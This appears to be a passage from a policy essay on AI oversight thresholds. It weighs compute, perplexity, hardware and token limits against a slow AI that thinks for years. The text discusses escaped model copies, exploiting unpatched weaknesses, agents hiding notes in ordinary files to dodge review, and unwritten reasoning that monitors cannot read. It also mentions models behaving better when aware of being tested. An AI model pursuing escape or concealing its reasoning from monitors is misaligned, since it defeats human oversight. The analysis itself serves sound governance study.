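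A model also stays in service much longer than any single run lasts. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days. To think for sixteen months, a system would need someone to keep paying for the run, or a way to use notes to continue its thinking across many shorter runs.

Companies retire models mainly to free computing capacity. Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Companies can retire a model much faster if they suspect a problem. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, but makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on an emergency basis if it has security problems.

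Caswell (2026) explains in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retired AI models are rarely deleted. Some keep running out of public view, and Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term. A stored model could last for decades, but it can't think while nobody is running it.

Replacement is mainly a problem for an AI that is still planning its escape. A copy that had already escaped to another server could go on thinking after its developer retired the official version, as long as the copy could pay for electricity and hardware.

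### Rivals and defenders who also learn

An escaped copy would still have to deal with its successors. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in 2026, while Opus 4.5 was still in service. If a copy of Opus 4.5 had escaped at the start of the year, its pursuers could have used any of the five by autumn. Nesov's AIs, which fit a century of theory into six months, avoid this problem only because they think much faster than everyone else.

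One reply to Erdil's post argued that an escaped AI without special hardware would be "so slow as to be effectively dead". The commenter imagined armed forces hunting it down with AIs that run on custom chips and think up to a million times faster. Another participant answered that people would first have to build military AIs they could trust. If the escaped AI used a trick that the military AI could not understand, extra speed would only make the military AI fail more often. The escaped AI might also find software that runs well on old hardware.

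Defenders can spoil a plan without knowing about it, because ordinary repairs and upgrades can remove a weakness it relies on. If that weakness has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten years (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). New software also brings new weaknesses, and a patient AI could watch for one that suited it. But it would have to use that weakness before anyone repaired it, which is much harder for a slow thinker.

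## What follows for oversight thresholds

An AI that thinks slowly and needs years to escape gives people years to notice it, but only if something they measure changes in that time. Governments and AI companies rely heavily on oversight thresholds to decide when extra rules or safeguards apply. Suppose a company runs a model on a project for an hour, then runs the same model on it for a year. The second run might achieve far more, yet most quantities that people use or propose as thresholds would be the same for both runs.

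| Threshold | What people measure | Whether it changes when the same model thinks for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations performed to build the model | No |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text after its first stage of training | No |
| Capability | Scores on tests of the finished model | Only if the tests allow long runs |
| Hardware | Speed, memory or manufacturing process | No, but a memory limit also restricts what long thinking can achieve |
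| Running time | Hours or tokens spent on a task | Yes |

### Training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) as well as the original training run. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

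Lawmakers chose training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training, and for years it was a fairly good guide to ability. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that test-time compute weakens this link. A model trained below the threshold may perform like one trained above it if it thinks for long enough. If language models behaved like the programs in Andy Jones's Hex experiments, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the threshold compute and make up the difference by letting it think roughly 15 times as long.

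Adding the computation from long runs to the training total would hardly help. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If a week of human work takes two billion tokens, which fits AISI's findings, the 2,000 working weeks of a forty-year career come to

2,000 × 2 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²³ operations

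This is less than 1% of California's threshold. A system could do a career's worth of work without adding much to the computation counted under the law.

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to the ability of new models, however long they think. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases much less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run, because better algorithms now contribute more than larger runs. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

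A training threshold could still be useful for deciding which models people must examine closely. Training seems to determine how much a model gains from extra time, so a low enough threshold would include every model that can benefit much from a long run. But lawmakers would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, and they would still need another way to judge the models above it.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the total computation that companies spend on improving AI, rather than the size of any one training run. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Such a limit could delay models that use their time better, but it would not by itself restrict how long anyone runs an existing model.

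### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (late November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold based on what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. He argued that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare models and set shared safety standards. Each company would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

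The measurement applies to the base model, the product of the first stage of training (pretraining), before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The tester shows the model part of a text and records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. After repeating this for n tokens, the tester computes

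loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower value is better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.693.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token is 37% at GPT-3.5's loss and 47% at the mathematics model's, and it would be about 50% in the range where he expects those further abilities.

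A limit at 0.70 might soon begin to matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, has a loss of 0.761. At the recent rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about five months.

Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts each token, so it stays the same however long the finished model later thinks. A perplexity limit therefore can't detect a system that becomes more capable only by thinking for longer.

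OpenAI's history shows how much this leaves out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, it is hard to know where to set a safe limit.

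On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported related limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how smart superintelligence may become and to require safeguards before each step up. In a statement that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

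Whether such a limit would apply to a long thinker depends on how evaluators compare it with people. If they compare output per hour, the limit would exempt an AI that does as much in an hour as a capable person, even if it works for a century. This is the kind of system described in the claim about long thinking. If they instead compare the AI's total achievements with what any one person could achieve in a lifetime, it might be far above the limit by the end of the century, but evaluators would have to predict the results of that very long run before allowing it.

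Kaplan published Anthropic's answer on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomed the proposal and released Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit. One is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

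| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to about 133 and then to 140.5.

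These comparisons don't measure the effect of thinking time alone. OpenAI trained o1 to reason well and also let it reason at length, and the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 includes both changes. The distinction hardly matters for a perplexity limit, which would miss both changes.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make their losses look worse without harming their products, for instance by changing how they end pretraining or by training the model on an additional objective. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by reporting a worse figure. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it. Because −ln 0 is infinite, the model's perplexity on ordinary text is also infinite, even though the model could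 still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. A small mistake in how training rewards a model can teach it to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he compared four Claude models that went through similar training after pretraining. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its better score.

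Pachocki's side has a good counterargument. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but thinks the models that monitor for bad behaviour can improve along with the models they monitor. Perplexity might therefore be a useful warning sign of hidden thinking, even though it is a poor measure of long thinking.

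To estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, Ivanov measured how fast Epoch index scores rose at constant perplexity across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52% of the overall rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress.

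Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to those companies, especially after a limit gave them a reason to focus on other methods. His result helps answer one criticism of OpenAI's graph. Ord was concerned that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI took the measurements. One possible problem is that newer models train on more code, so they may do especially well on a test made of code. Ivanov got similar results with code and with ordinary web text.

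*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared. A limit that applied to both companies would need a shared test. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with the finished model's capability scores, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, only tests of the finished model could show what extra thinking adds, and only if they ran long enough.

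### Limits on hardware

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, wants governments to restrict computing hardware. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* describes two of MIRI's proposed limits, one on hardware made with a manufacturing process of 28 nanometres or smaller, and one on hardware that can perform 15,840 trillion operations per second or more. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips reach the second limit, at about 990 trillion operations per second each.

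A machine just below that limit would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for training, so training a large model on it would be very slow. But how much thinking an existing model could do on it depends on how much computation a human-level mind needs. The table uses three estimates of this: Karnofsky's assumption for an AI and two of Cogliati's figures for emulating a human brain. The last column shows how long the machine would need to do 80,000 hours of thinking, the equivalent of a forty-year career.

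| Operations per second for one human-speed mind | Human-speed minds the machine could support | Time for 80,000 hours of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 158 | 3 weeks |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Cogliati, earlier figure) | 0.79 | 11.5 years |
| 10¹⁸ (Cogliati, later figure) | 0.016 | 576 years |

If the first estimate is right, MIRI's limit would allow a team of human-level AIs on one machine, though none of them would think for longer than three weeks. If the third is right, even one human-level AI would be far too slow to escape in any realistic period, unless it found a way to use more hardware.

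Cogliati thinks MIRI chose its limits to prevent superintelligence, not AGI. Yudkowsky and Byrnes share his view that a good personal computer could probably run an AGI. If they are right, the limits would still allow AGI on machines that anyone can buy. An AGI would be less capable than a superintelligence, but it might gain independence by thinking for a long time.

Cogliati also describes how a stricter limit could do harm. Let A be the least hardware that can run any AGI, and E the least that can run an ethical one, meaning an AGI that can reliably choose actions that don't harm others. An ethical AGI is still an AGI, so E can't be smaller than A. He thinks E is probably larger, because deleting the parts that work out what would harm others leaves a simpler program. A legal limit between A and E would then permit dangerous AGIs while ruling out ethical ones.

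Suppose, for illustration, that under a limit above E there is a 90% chance that someone builds an AGI, and that this AGI has a 10% chance of being ethical. The chance of a dangerous AGI is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If a limit between A and E reduced the chance of an AGI to 50%, any AGI built would be dangerous, but the chance of a dangerous AGI would still be lower, at 50%. Cogliati accepts that more computing power makes an AGI more likely, so his argument shows that a limit between A and E could be worse than a looser one, but not that it usually would be.

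Readers of his post raised other objections. One thought an AGI had only an infinitesimal chance of turning out ethical by luck, which would make the gap unimportant. Another pointed out that less hardware is needed as methods improve. Cogliati answered that he meant the minimum hardware needed with any possible technology, and admitted that this makes the limits hard to determine.

Cogliati's own solution is to go far below A. In *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (2025), he calculates that 64 KiB of total storage is definitely too little for an "independence gaining AGI", and that 2 MiB is very likely too little. Current AI systems tend to use at least 1 GiB, 512 times the larger limit. His upper bound is a brain emulation, which he thinks needs about a petabyte of memory, roughly 500 million times 2 MiB. The amount an AGI really needs could lie almost anywhere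 in between.

At six bytes per word, 64 KiB holds about 11,000 English words and 2 MiB about 350,000. Everything an AGI used would have to fit into that space, including its program, its knowledge of the world and its notes on the current plan. Compression would help somewhat, but the machine could store no more after a thousand years than on its first day. If Cogliati's estimates are right, a memory limit would therefore stop an AI that relies on long thinking, which a speed limit could not do.

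Cogliati's limit of 2,048 KiB would mean giving up almost all of modern computing. He suggests machines with 512 KiB of memory and two 720 KiB floppy disk drives, for a total of 1,952 KiB. They could perform ten million operations per second and perhaps have a modem that carries 1,200 bits per second, which would take 83 days to download 1 GiB. Licensed users could have 1 GiB and a billion operations per second for research unrelated to AI. He would also work towards closing factories that make advanced chips. If circuits had features no smaller than 10 micrometres, any computer above his limit would be expensive.

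Cogliati doesn't know whether humanity should adopt his proposal. He wrote it on a computer with 24 GB of memory, and would gladly exchange that computer for one with 512 KB and a floppy drive if that removed the danger from uncontrolled AGI and nuclear weapons. He expects most people to be hard to persuade, because the proposed limits are far below the capacity of the computers they already own.

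Removable disks are also a loophole in a memory limit when the concern is a program that can wait for decades. About 1,460 floppy disks hold 1 GiB, and a person could keep swapping them on request. Swapping would make the program very slow, but the delay would be much less of a handicap than it would be for a program in a race. A strict memory limit would have to cover all the storage a program could ever use, including text on paper that people type back in.

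Trazzi and Yampolskiy's *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) makes the less drastic proposal of limiting an AGI's computing power and memory and giving it human weaknesses on certain tasks, so that its abilities would be closer to a person's. Running AI on deliberately slow hardware is a simpler version of the same idea.

A limit on speed alone doesn't limit the total amount of thinking, because people can still add copies or let the system run for longer. An AI held to exactly human speed would get through a forty-year career's thinking in about nine years, and a thousand such AIs would together do as much in about three and a half days. Limiting the AI's memory to human size as well wouldn't change this much if it could keep notes, as people do. A speed limit would mostly give people more calendar time to repair weaknesses and replace the system before its plan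 is ready. That time could be very valuable as long as someone is still monitoring the system after nine years.

### Whether tests run for long enough

Capability tests could detect what longer thinking adds, but the result depends on the token budget. In AISI's example, a hacking model that succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens gained about 5.4 percentage points each time its budget doubled. With a 50% threshold for extra safeguards, the model would fall short at 50 million tokens but reach the threshold at about 660 million if the trend continued. A tester using the smaller budget would then conclude that the model doesn't need the safeguards, even though an attacker using the larger one could reach a 50% success rate.

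AISI's longest hacking tests use 100 million tokens, a tenth of what one recent model used in MirrorCode. Many tests use far fewer. McFadyen and colleagues give 64,000 tokens as the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam.

Evaluators could make such results more informative by reporting scores at several budgets and noting whether they were still rising at the largest. If they were, the final score is only a minimum. A plateau is more reassuring, though a newer model or better instructions may start scores rising again. A threshold could also include a safety margin, so that a model whose score was still rising quickly would need extra safeguards well before it reached the threshold.

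Long tests also take time that companies may not want to give. Landymore reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A model that writes 50 tokens a second could produce about 60 million tokens in one unbroken run in that time. Testers could start thousands of runs at once, but none could last longer than two weeks, which is about 3% of the time GPT-5 is due to spend in service.

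Tests that begin at public release would come even later. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. People inside the company were already using the stronger model. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. It has also begun to report how well it oversees agents' actions on its own systems. If outside evaluators can follow those agents for months, they may learn things about long runs that a two-week test would not show.

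### Limits on how long a system may run

Companies could also limit running time directly. They already count tokens to charge customers, so they could require a review whenever an agent had used, say, 50 million tokens on one project. The limit would be based on how much an agent had thought, which is what the claim about long thinking depends on, and it would take effect while people still controlled the hardware.

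Tokens are a better unit than hours for oversight thresholds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million in a day, while one that writes 1,500 a second on special hardware produces about 130 million. A one-day limit would let the faster model do 30 times as much thinking. A token limit would allow both the same amount, although it would restrict weaker models more because they need more tokens for the same work.

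Notes create a larger problem, because twenty runs of 50 million tokens can amount to one run of a billion if each begins by reading what the last one wrote. The company would have to count all the runs that share notes as one project, but an agent could try to avoid review by hiding its notes in ordinary files or code comments. Deleting everything between runs would close this gap but make most long projects impossible.

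Much of that long work is useful. Agents that write compilers or rebuild old software need enormous budgets, and a company that stopped them after a day would lose business to one that didn't. Pausing agents for review costs less than stopping them, especially if the number of tokens allowed between reviews depends on what the agent can access. An agent proving theorems on an isolated computer might run for months between reviews, while one with passwords to the company's servers might need a review every day.

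The reviewers would have far too much to read. At 200 words a minute and one word per token, a billion tokens would take a person more than 83,000 hours to read, longer than a forty-year career. Other AI models would have to do most of the reading and pass suspicious parts to people. A long thinker does have one disadvantage, since every extra day of planning leaves more text in which a monitor might notice the plan.

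That holds only if the system has to write its thoughts down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. In a standard transformer, the number of layers limits this. A new design could let a model pass unwritten thoughts from one step to the next, so it could develop a long plan without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Redwood wants AI companies to disclose how much unwritten thinking their designs allow.
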